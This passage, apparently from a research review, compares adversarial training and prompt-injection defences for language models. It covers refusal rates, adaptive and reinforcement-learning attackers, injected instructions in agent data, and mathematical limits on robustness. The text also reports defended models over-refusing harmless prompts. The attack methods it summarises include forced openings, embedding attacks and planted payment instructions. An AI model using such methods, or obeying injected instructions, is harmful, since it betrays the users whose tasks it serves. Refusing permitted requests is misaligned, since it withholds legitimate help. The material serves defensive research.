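|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no added defence | 91 | 92 | 99 | 29 | 98 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen, DAT | 6 | 35 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 44 | 50 |
| Qwen, ASD | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 14 | 31 |
| Qwen, DAT then ASD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 35 |
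| Llama, no added defence | 59 | 70 | 100 | 37 | 99 | 100 | 80 |
| Llama, DAT | 2 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 47 | 42 |
| Llama, ASD | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 44 |

These are the lowest success rates of any method in the comparison, but they come mostly from kinds of attack that ASD was trained on. Its training used GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N, Inpainting and AutoDAN, and on Llama it also used unaltered requests. The test used new requests but the same kinds of attack, including the strong version of PAIR that DAT was not trained on. The comparison with DAT is therefore uneven, and a new kind of attack might succeed against ASD much more often than these figures suggest.

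The 8% on Llama is probably also a little too low. The ASD team ran ten rounds of training and reported the seventh because it had the lowest attack success rate on the test requests. The rate was 14% after the ninth round and 16% after the tenth. Each method had only one training run, so nobody knows how much of this variation is due to chance.

The seventh-round Llama model also resisted attacks better on training requests than on new ones. When the team attacked it on the 100 training requests, one of about 228,000 attempts succeeded. Attacks succeeded on eight of the 100 new requests. Heavier sampling explains part of the gap, since direct sampling accounted for five of the eight and the test sampled each unaltered request 1,000 times, compared with 256 times in training. Best-of-N accounted for the other three.

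The ASD team tested whether Qwen models could recover after starting to comply. They forced the models to begin with up to 16 tokens of a compliant answer, using 59 such openings, and then let them continue. No training run had included forced openings. With no forced opening, both DAT and ASD almost always refused. After eight forced tokens, DAT no longer refused directly, while ASD still did in a substantial share of cases. But DAT seldom went on to give the harmful answer, because its output usually broke down into repetition or stopped.

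On Llama, ASD had no such advantage. After eight forced tokens, the ASD and DAT versions both complied 9% of the time, and the DAT version explicitly refused more often (16% against 6%). So ASD clearly improved recovery on only one of the two models tested. Its low attack success rates on Llama must have come mainly from refusing at the start.

How much recovery matters also depends on the threat model. Anyone running an open model can write the beginning of its answer, but many chatbot users can't. Xu and colleagues exclude these forced openings from their survey to cover only failures that come from the model's own behaviour. Recovery could still matter without a forced opening, because an ordinary jailbreak may also get a model to start complying.

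### What the extra robustness costs

In the ASD team's tests, undefended Qwen answered 84% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. That share fell to 50% with DAT, 35% with DAT and ASD combined, and 31% with ASD alone.

The models often seemed to react to a word regardless of its meaning. XSTest includes homonyms, such as "killing" a computer program that has stopped responding. The original Qwen refused 8% of these, DAT 20% and ASD 68%. For figurative language, the rates were 4%, 28% and 64%. In one case, ASD called a request to end a program inappropriate and then explained how to do it. The ASD team cautions that these patterns don't establish what the model has learned, but they look more like avoidance of certain words than a better understanding of harm.

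After one, three, five and seven rounds of ASD on Llama, the success rate for any attack was 93%, 34%, 23% and 8%, while the share of harmless prompts answered was 73%, 60%, 57% and 44%. Some of the robustness may therefore come from the model refusing more prompts of every kind.

For a single round of training on Llama, the ASD team removed the penalty for changed behaviour in ordinary conversations. The success rate for any attack fell to 1%, which would make the model one of the most robust in the study if judged on attacks alone, but it answered none of the 250 harmless prompts.

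Standard tests of knowledge do not reveal excessive refusal. ASD's accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original models', because those questions give a model little reason to refuse. XSTest probably overstates the problem, because it deliberately uses prompts near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. A refusal rate of 68% there does not mean that a model would refuse 68% of ordinary requests.

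A supporter can point out that more robust models do not always refuse more harmless prompts. In Hu and colleagues' tests on Llama, DAT and CAT both answered 46% of harmless prompts, although DAT failed on 36% of harmful requests and CAT on 88%. When Hu and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty and the number of search steps, DAT resisted Inpainting better than the methods they compared it with at each level of helpfulness. Better coverage thus made the model more robust without making it less helpful than earlier adversarial training did. But the undefended model answered 66% of the harmless prompts, so all of these methods still made it considerably less helpful.

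Circuit Breakers seems to avoid this drawback. In the ASD team's tests, it answered 79% of the harmless prompts, compared with 80% for the undefended Llama. However, Hu and colleagues warn that its developers included XSTest in its training data, so the score may not hold for other harmless prompts.

The two models also refuse differently. The ASD team sent the test requests to DAT's Qwen model 100,000 times and got only 268 different answers, one of which made up 99.66% of the total. The team then measured the probability each model gave to a fixed set of refusals with other wordings. DAT had made its stock phrase, "Sorry, I can't do that.", more likely and other refusals far less likely, while ASD had made all of them somewhat more likely. DAT seems to have taught the model to refuse with one sentence, which may be why its answers break down when an attacker prevents it from starting with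 that sentence.

### Attackers who study the defence

All the attacks so far were standard ones. Circuit Breakers has also faced adaptive attacks twice, with bad results both times.

The developers of circuit breakers had reported that attacks on the embeddings succeeded on 15.7% of requests for one model and 9.6% for another. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted these figures because an attacker who can change the embeddings without limit should always succeed, as such attackers had in other fields. They raised the attack's success rate to 57.2% and 51.7% with some simple changes. When they also sampled 20 answers per request and counted the attack as successful if it worked in any of them, the rate was 100% for both models.

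Schwinn and Geisler call such attacks unrealistically strong when a company keeps its model private, since outsiders can send the model only text. The same attack also succeeded every time against three models without Circuit Breakers. It is mainly useful for checking the evaluation, and the original evaluation failed that check.

*The Attacker Moves Second* removed the remaining doubt by attacking with text alone. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompts against Circuit Breakers, and the attacking model succeeded on every HarmBench request. They tested 12 defences in all, and the original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it had not merely fooled the automatic judge.

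The defences varied a good deal in design, but the results were similar:

- Two defences that add instructions to the prompt went from success rates as low as 1% against fixed attacks to more than 95%.
- Two models trained to resist prompt injection, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, failed on every case tested and on 96% of cases respectively.
- Three of the four filters that screen for malicious text let through more than 90% of attacks, and the other let through 71%.
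- MELON, which runs the model twice and compares its actions, failed 76% of the time against an attacker who didn't know how it worked and 95% of the time against one who did.

People found successful attacks more reliably than automated search did. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants and compared them with an automated search on a subset of scenarios. The search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time. This is a problem for adversarial training, which needs an attacker that can run thousands of times without human help. If the best automated methods miss attacks that people find, a model can do well against every attack in its training loop and still fail in use.

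Nasr and colleagues nevertheless make an exception for adversarial training in the strict sense. They say that training against a fixed set of attacks does not generalise, but that optimising new attacks during training has produced meaningful robustness, at least "for the space of attacks used during optimization". Supporters draw the same distinction in section 2. However, the evidence for this exception comes from image classifiers, where limiting the change to each pixel to 8/255 sets a much clearer boundary than any available for language.

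One of the 12 defences also shows that the exception may guarantee little. Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector, had been fine-tuned with a min-max objective of the kind in section 1 to make it sensitive to adaptive attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker still evaded it in every case, by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it. An attack like this can succeed because it lies outside the range of attacks that the training searched.

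R2D2, CAT, latent training, MixAT, DAT and ASD all search for new attacks during training, so they fall under the exception. None of them was among the 12. Hu and colleagues tested DAT with standard attacks, and the ASD team did the same for both DAT and ASD. Neither evaluation included a contest among human attackers or an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the finished model.

The ASD team made new attacks on DAT's Qwen model while preparing to train it further. At least one attack succeeded on 49 of the 100 training requests, and 130 of the 144 successful prompts came from PAIR. Forcing the model to begin a compliant answer targeted a specific weakness of DAT more closely, but it mostly produced broken text instead of harmful help, which counts in DAT's favour. Someone who designed an attack for DAT or ASD could also use all the standard ones, so the 44% and 14% on Qwen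 are minimum estimates of what such an attacker could achieve, apart from errors by the judge.

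## Whether agents can be trained to ignore planted instructions

A chatbot can deal with a jailbreak by refusing, but refusal is a poor response to a prompt injection, because the user has asked for something legitimate. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from AgentDojo, a public set of everyday tasks for testing agents. The user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. Suppose somebody has added a line telling the agent to pay a second account too. The agent has to ignore that line and still take the new rent from the text around it, because stopping work altogether would block the attack but leave the rent unpaid.

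The agent can't just look for harmful content either. One of the injections that Chen and colleagues use in training is a harmless question about the origins of yoga, which the user didn't ask, planted in the data for a recipe request. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, use the rule that retrieved text may supply facts for the user's goal but may not authorise a new goal. This rule doesn't protect against false facts. If an attacker altered the rent figure in the notice, an agent that followed the rule perfectly would still pay the wrong amount.

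An attack success rate should be reported alongside how often the agent finishes the user's task, both with and without an attack, because a defence can block injections and also make the agent finish fewer tasks. In a test by He and colleagues on the small model Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags, cut the success rate of one kind of injection from 46% to 0.2%. But the share of attacked cases in which the agent finished the user's task also fell, from 32% without the filter to 16% with it.

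### Marking text as data

A language model normally receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. *StruQ* (2024) separates them with a program called a front-end, which puts the trusted instructions in one marked field and the retrieved text in another. Fine-tuning then plants instructions in the second field and trains the model to answer as it would have without them, so that it learns to follow only the instructions in the first. The front-end has to prevent an attacker's text from being read as part of the instruction field. Attackers can still imitate the markers, so the model also has to learn to ignore imitations.

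SecAlign, a later method, also trains the model on what it should not answer. Each example contains a planted instruction and comes with two answers, a desirable one to the user's request and an undesirable one to the planted instruction. Let $g$ be the probability that the model in training gives to the desirable answer, divided by the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, and let $b$ be the same ratio for the undesirable answer. Training reduces

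$$L=\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{g}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. At the start the two models agree, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the desirable answer and cuts that of the undesirable one to a tenth. The loss then falls to about 0.55.

Chen and colleagues found that SecAlign could make agents nearly useless. Its training examples usually put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In the rent example, the last instruction was the user's own request, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way returned an empty answer. The accounting agent in section 3 learned a similar shortcut when it learned to recognise round balances.

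Their improved version, Meta SecAlign, puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data. It also takes both sample answers from the model as it was before the defensive training, instead of from an old dataset. Varying the position raised the share of AgentDojo tasks that the Llama model completed from 15.5% to 84.5%, above the undefended model's 59.8%. Attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% without a defence. No attacks succeeded on the same test against two of the variants that Chen and colleagues rejected, but both completed only 15.5% of the tasks, and an agent that does so little is hard to hijack.

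The improvement may not carry over fully to smaller models. When He and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, it completed 30% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 40% for the undefended model.

StruQ and Meta SecAlign train on injections built from fixed templates, so they lack the search for attacks that defines adversarial training. They resist fixed attacks well, but the adaptive attackers in section 5 beat StruQ every time and Meta SecAlign in 96% of cases.

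### Attackers that repeat themselves

An obvious improvement is to replace the templates with injections from an automated attacker, as in the RL-Hammer experiment in section 3, which had mixed results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports that training reduced the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%, although the rate for one family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The success rate of an attacker that kept rewriting its injections fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. But the trained model was considerably less useful, completing 49.5% of ordinary tasks instead of 61.9%.

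The same four researchers examined the problem more closely in *PIPETTE*, so the two papers are not independent confirmations. They ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against undefended models on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith hijacked 69% of the tasks at least once and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer hijacked 33% and produced 4,282.

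He and colleagues then trained copies of each model on each collection and tested them with three unseen attacks on 40 AgentDojo tasks. The training methods were reinforcement learning and imitation, in which the model copies the actions it took when there was no injection. The table gives the percentage success rate of the most effective of the three attacks. The last column is for the team's own attacker, PIPETTE-Red.

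| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | PIPETTE-Red's injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 47.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 27.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the attacker that found far more injections produced a much weaker defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* gives the counts as 19 hijacked tasks versus 11. In the other rows, PISmith and RL-Hammer differ by only one or two tasks, and one of those rows favours PISmith. The two Llama collections were nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 injections, so they provide little evidence about the effect of size. The training method made a bigger difference than the choice of attacker. With the same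 PISmith injections, Qwen3-4B was hijacked on 47.5% of tasks after reinforcement learning and 12.5% after imitation. The experiment shows that a larger collection of attacks does not always produce a better defence, but it does not show that a larger collection usually produces a worse one.

He and colleagues think the cause is partly a lack of variety in the attacks. An attacker that earns reward for every success tends to find one trick and reuse it across tasks. Both attackers had incentives to vary the wording of an injection, but not how it redirects the agent. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it met its variety target by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. OpenAI had earlier observed that automated attackers often repeat known strategies.

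### Rewarding new tricks

PIPETTE-Red adds a reward for attacks that work in a new way. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out the particular task. A technique called sparse dictionary learning then reduces these descriptions to 32 basic strategies, chosen so that a combination of a few of them approximates each description. Another language model grades how fully the known strategies explain a new injection, from 0 to 1. If $E$ is the grade, and $s$ is 1 when the injection works and 0 when it doesn't, the attacker earns a bonus of

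$$r=s\,(1-E).$$

An injection that rewords a known strategy has an $E$ near 1 and earns almost no bonus. If the known strategies explain a quarter of an injection, the bonus is 0.75. Gibberish earns nothing because it doesn't hijack the agent. PIPETTE rebuilds the list of strategies every 25 training steps and keeps what it has learned about old ones, so the attacker can't keep earning the bonus for the same strategy.

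He and his colleagues also used a model to grade how well each attacker's strategies explained a set of unseen injections. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer levelled off near 0.20, while PIPETTE-Red reached about 0.60. These grades are only suggestive, because the team has not checked the grading model against human judgement.

PIPETTE-Red's injections produced the strongest defence in every row of the table, but they were also the most numerous, with 8,299 for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. A test in the team's earlier paper came closer to separating them. The team trained a new defender on each of five successive batches of attacks. Without a bonus for variety, the success rate of an unseen attack rose from 20% for the first defender to 25% for the last. With the bonus, it fell from 50% to 20%. Most of that fall reflects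 a bad first batch, and the last defenders differ by only five percentage points. Training on equal-sized samples from a varied and a repetitive collection would be a cleaner test.

### Teaching the agent to check its actions

The other half of PIPETTE trains the defender. The model first learns to check, before acting, whether the text it has just read is an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned action serves the user's goal. It then trains on tasks that contain attacks and earns a reward only if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. An agent that gives up halfway gets the same zero as one that an attacker hijacks, so the reward doesn't indicate which mistake the model made.

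He and colleagues therefore also score individual tokens. During training they know exactly where the injection is, so they can evaluate the agent's output under two opposite notes, one telling it to ignore the injection and the other telling it to obey. If $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of a token $y$ under the two notes, its score is

$$r_{\text{tok}}(y)=\log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}.$$

A token scores about 1.39 if its probability is 40% under the first note and 10% under the second, and about -1.39 if those probabilities are swapped. Training then subtracts the average score and encourages tokens consistent with ignoring the injection, while discouraging those consistent with obeying it.

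The team added these parts one at a time on Qwen3-4B. Reinforcement learning on PIPETTE-Red's injections, with the simple reward alone, reduced one unseen attack's success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the two questions reduced it to 2.4%, and adding the token scores reduced it to 1.4%. Most of the protection against this attack came from the collection of injections and the simple reward. The questions improved usefulness more than protection, raising the share of user tasks completed during attacks from 45% to 57%. With the token scores as well, the model completed 65% of ordinary tasks, against 62% for the undefended model. The gain is only three tasks out of 97, but the refusal training in section 5 caused a loss.

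### Attackers with 250 tries

After training, fixed injections on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, on average, against both small models. Attackers that watched the agent and rewrote their injections, for up to about 250 attempts per task, succeeded more often. One was a tree search, which develops the most promising of several drafts. Another was a genetic search, which keeps a varied collection of drafts and alters them. The next table gives their results on the 40 tasks, in percent. SecOPD is a competing method that trains a model to act as it would if the injection were absent.

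| Model | Defence | Tree search succeeded | Genetic search succeeded | User's task finished during genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 2.5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0 | 2.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0 | 70.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0 | 30.0 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5 | 5.0 | 90.0 |
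| GPT-OSS-20B | No added defence | 50.0 | 92.5 | 85.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0 | 10.0 | 82.5 |

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had already been trained on which instructions to obey first, but the genetic search still hijacked it on 37 of the 40 tasks. PIPETTE reduced that to four.

With so few tasks, the rates are imprecise. Four successes in 40 are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 24%, and even zero in 40 is compatible with a true rate of 7%. These ranges assume a random sample, but He and colleagues chose tasks on which simple attacks had already hijacked Qwen3-4B, which makes the test harder than ordinary use.

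The test was easy in other ways. The model writing the injections had only 4 billion parameters, and the researchers gave it no instructions specific to PIPETTE. The genetic search hijacked Meta SecAlign on 12.5% of tasks, far below the 96% in section 5. This gap suggests that a stronger attacker would also do better against PIPETTE, although the two tests differ in more than the attacker, and even the undefended Llama model was hard to hijack in this one.

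PIPETTE also searches for attacks only once, against the undefended model. The team leaves repeated rounds to future work and acknowledges that a single search can't reveal weaknesses that first appear in the trained agent. In Go, the defender that had beaten all its earlier attackers lost to a new attacker trained against its final version.

### What developers do

He et al. cite Google's work on Gemini and OpenAI's on Atlas as examples of developers combining automated attackers with adversarial training. According to *AutoPI* (2026), the testing process for Gemini 4 rewards new manipulation techniques, but Google has not published how it classifies them or how many the process has covered. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the coverage gap this testing has closed.

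OpenAI's automated attacker for the Atlas browser agent, described in section 1, has an advantage over outside attackers because it can read the agent's private reasoning. It found attacks that led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In December 2025, OpenAI gave no attack success rates for the agent before or after retraining.

In July 2026, OpenAI published measurements for a new attacker in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defenders learn at the same time. To plant an instruction, the attacker can change either one thing the defender reads, such as a search result, or a few unimportant files. The attacker earns a reward if the planted instruction works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing its task. The training used roughly as much compute as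 the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models.

In OpenAI's early trials with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. This result supports He and colleagues' explanation, and it comes from a separate team working at a much larger scale. To fix the problem, OpenAI trained the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses, which doesn't require anyone to define or count strategies.

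OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that the attacker hijacked an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of scenarios copied from a public contest, compared with 13% for human attackers. In section 5, people did better than automated search, but that comparison counted the combined results of more than 500 participants. If GPT-Red's advantage holds up, developers have an attacker that is more capable than a typical human attacker and can be run thousands of times during training. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find classes of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

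OpenAI used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time, and reported several results:

- In the contest scenarios, new attacks by GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time.
- None of the attacks that people had written for the contest succeeded.
- The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in groups that OpenAI had held back from training, including all its coding tasks.
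- GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded 0.05% of the time. These are messages in the conversation itself that try to override instructions with higher authority, so this figure is not about planted instructions.

The held-back groups of attacks are the best evidence on coverage. These attacks had worked before, so resisting most of them is an achievement, but the model still failed almost half the time in the worst group. Grading errors account for some of the failures. The perfect score against human attacks is weaker evidence, because people wrote those attacks against earlier models and could not revise them for GPT-5.6.

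The result below 4% has a similar weakness. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 while preparing an attack, but its training had ended before GPT-5.6 learned from its injections. An attacker trained against the finished model would be a harder test. OpenAI also says the training left GPT-5.6's normal abilities unaffected and did not make it refuse legitimate requests, but the announcement gives no figures.

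Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI write that robustness to prompt injection "remains far from solved", and the company earlier doubted, in a statement quoted in section 1, that it ever will be. They still expect further progress, because each more robust model should give the next attacker a harder target to practise on.

### One gap or an endless series

OpenAI's experience partly fits the critics' prediction of endless new weaknesses. An early version of GPT-Red found attacks that could mislead an agent with text imitating the agent's own reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, such attacks succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, which had already had substantial robustness training. The rate was below 10% for GPT-5.6, which was trained with GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI says it has kept finding new threats that break existing models as it has scaled up its search.

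But developers can eventually fix all of an agent's weaknesses if each repair also protects against attacks that nobody has found yet. Suppose an agent has 100 undiscovered classes of weakness. If each round of training removes only one class, the developers need 100 rounds. If each round also removes 5% of the other classes, they need about 36. But if new abilities, such as reading images, also add six classes per round, about 100 classes remain however long the developers continue. Wallace and colleagues also observe that new abilities and uses give attackers more opportunities.

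The results on held-back attacks show that repairs spread to some extent. The two questions in PIPETTE might help them spread further, because a model can check an action against the user's goal however the attacker words the injection. In the team's earlier paper, adding this kind of reasoning to training on the RL-Hammer injections reduced the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%. The rate for the attacker that kept rewriting its injections fell only from 40.0% to 27.5%, so the model had not learned to apply the check reliably.

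The coverage gap therefore looks partly repairable, but the published figures don't show whether developers are closing it faster than new abilities widen it. To find out, a developer could train a new attacker from scratch against each successive model and report how much compute the attacker needs to find a class of attack that works. OpenAI has published falling success rates for GPT-Red, but not how much compute it takes to train a new attacker that can reliably hijack GPT-5.6.

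## Whether mathematics rules out full robustness

A theorem could show that every future defence will fail, which no experiment can do. Researchers have proved several limits on robustness, each under particular assumptions about the data, the attacker or how a model learns. Most of these theorems concern image classifiers, because the size of a change to an image can be defined exactly using the brightness values of its pixels. A theorem counts against adversarial training only if its assumptions hold for the models that developers train and the inputs those models receive.

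### Errors on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. A classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A gradient attack that moved points along the inner sphere still found mistakes, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

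Their theorem explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Let $\mu$ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong and $n$ the number of dimensions. However the errors are arranged, the average distance $d$ from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$d\approx\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability $\mu$.

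The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, related to the fact that a ball has the smallest surface area for its volume. For an error region of a given size, the average distance from the rest of the sphere is greatest when the region is a round cap at one pole. But even a cap is close to most points, because in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies near its equator. A random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

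In 1,000 dimensions, that standard deviation is about 0.032. If the errors fill a cap with 0.1% of the surface, the cap begins 3.09 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of about 0.1. A typical point is therefore only about 0.1 from an error, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. Even if errors were as rare as one in ten billion, the ten nines that Christiano wanted, the distance would be only about 0.2.

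This theorem applies to every classifier, including adversarially trained ones, except one that makes no errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, suited to the problem, on an unlimited supply of new points, and it learned to separate the spheres perfectly. When they trained the same kind of network on only a million points, it made no mistakes in 20 million tests, but this time it had adversarial examples.

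### Why pictures may be different

Points on a sphere vary equally in every direction, but most of the variation in pictures lies along relatively few directions, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. If the data form a long, thin shape, errors can lie at one end of it, far from most examples.

Gilmer and colleagues checked this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical error region containing 1% of the digits, at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. The geometry therefore allows a classifier to be about five times as robust without making fewer ordinary errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, also concludes that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

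Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the geometric argument to data that can be unevenly spread. They scaled brightness values to run from 0 to 1, which makes each picture a point in a cube. Suppose a classifier assigns a certain class to at most half of the cube. Let $U$ be the greatest density of that class relative to an even spread, so $U$ is 1 for an evenly spread class and larger for a concentrated one. With probability at least

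$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^{2}}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

a random picture from the class is either misclassified already or within distance $\varepsilon$ of a point with another label. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The proof takes the part of the cube outside the class, which is at least half of it, and shows that extending this part by $\varepsilon$ covers nearly everything.

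The result depends heavily on $U$, which nobody knows for real pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 brightness values, so opposite corners of its cube are about 55 apart. If a class were spread evenly over the cube, at least 99.97% of its pictures would be misclassified or within distance 1 of a picture given another label. If instead every picture in the class were dark, with all its brightness values below one half, $U$ would be at least $2^{3072}$, and the formula would guarantee nothing until $\varepsilon$ reached about 18, a third of the distance between opposite corners.

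The formula also holds when $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each brightness value, as in the usual threat model. But at the usual limit of 8/255 it gives a negative number even for an evenly spread class, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues have a tighter version, which is useful mainly for classes that occupy a very small part of the cube.

Shafahi and colleagues also found that a large number of dimensions isn't enough to make a problem hard. Replacing each pixel of a digit with a block of identical pixels increases the number of dimensions, but it also increases the change needed to fool the best possible classifier. Digits enlarged in this way to 3,136 values have about as many dimensions as CIFAR-10 pictures, yet adversarially trained classifiers were far more robust on the digits. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the greater complexity of the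 CIFAR-10 pictures. They suspect that their adversarially trained digit classifiers were already close to the theoretical limit, in which case better training could improve them only slightly.

The theorem's definition of an adversarial example includes any nearby point with a different label, even if the altered picture really does show something else. Some of the failures the theorem guarantees may therefore be correct answers. The theorem would also apply to people, so it can't explain why people correctly label many attacked pictures that the best network gets wrong.

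*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses isoperimetry to prove that various networks with random weights have adversarial examples. This suggests that such networks are normally vulnerable before training, but it does not show that training must leave them vulnerable.

### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

The linear classifier in section 1 became more robust by ignoring 95 of its 100 features, but lost whatever information they held. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem in which every classifier has a trade-off of this kind.

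Each example has a label of +1 or -1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each of which is the label times a small number $\eta$, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.04. Each weak feature is almost useless by itself, but the sign of their average gives the right label 99.997% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.08 hardly affects the strong feature but can reverse all the weak signals, which makes the same rule wrong 99.997% of the time.

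If the strong feature is right with probability $p$, and a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, the theorem limits its robust accuracy to

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p$ at 95%, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

In the proof, an attacked +1 example usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that point to -1. But 5% of unaltered -1 examples look exactly like this, because their strong feature is wrong. A classifier that is 99% accurate has to call most of those examples -1, so it also misclassifies most of the attacked +1 examples. More data would not help, since the two kinds of example have the same distribution.

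Tsipras and colleagues prove that, on this problem, ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives ordinary accuracy above 99% but robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training gives 95% on both. The theorem therefore rules out near-perfect accuracy on both measures but allows a level that would be useful for many purposes.

It is unclear how closely real pictures resemble this problem. Adversarial training lowered the ordinary accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by about eight percentage points. The theorem would predict this kind of loss, but the loss could have other causes, including too little data. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier that is both accurate and robust may exist for standard datasets, and that existing models may just rely on fragile features.

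### The price in data, computation and size

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, consider two overlapping clouds of points centred on opposite vectors, $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The learner has to estimate $\theta$ from labelled examples. With their choice of noise, a single example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy, because many weak clues add up. To withstand a change of size $\varepsilon$ in every feature, the learner needs $m$ examples, where

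$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon^{2}\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\;\le\; m\;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^{2}\sqrt{d}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and $c$ and $c'$ are constants. The bound holds when $\varepsilon$ is large enough that one example is not sufficient, but no more than a quarter of the typical size of a feature's average. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the number of examples needed grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

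A learner with few examples can estimate $\theta$ only roughly. As far as the learner can tell, new examples from the two classes come from clouds whose centres are so close together that a small shift makes the clouds coincide. Once the attacker applies that shift, no classifier does better than guessing. No learning method, including adversarial training, can avoid this, however much computation it uses. But enough data removes the obstacle, so the theorem supports Hu and colleagues' emphasis on coverage more than it supports the claim that adversarial training cannot succeed.

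Even the need for extra data depends on the problem. In a second example, every feature is either +1 or -1. A classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding each feature to the nearer value, and one training example is then enough for robustness too. Schmidt and colleagues built a similar step into networks for handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, and the networks needed much less data. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network resisted attacks on nearly all its training pictures but on only 47% of new ones, a gap that a shortage of data would produce.

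Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why existing classifiers fail: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. They argue against the data explanation because, if a robust classifier exists among $N$ candidates, a learner with unlimited computation can find one about as good from a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of $N$. For $2^{1000}$ candidates, the number of examples needed is proportional to 1,000.

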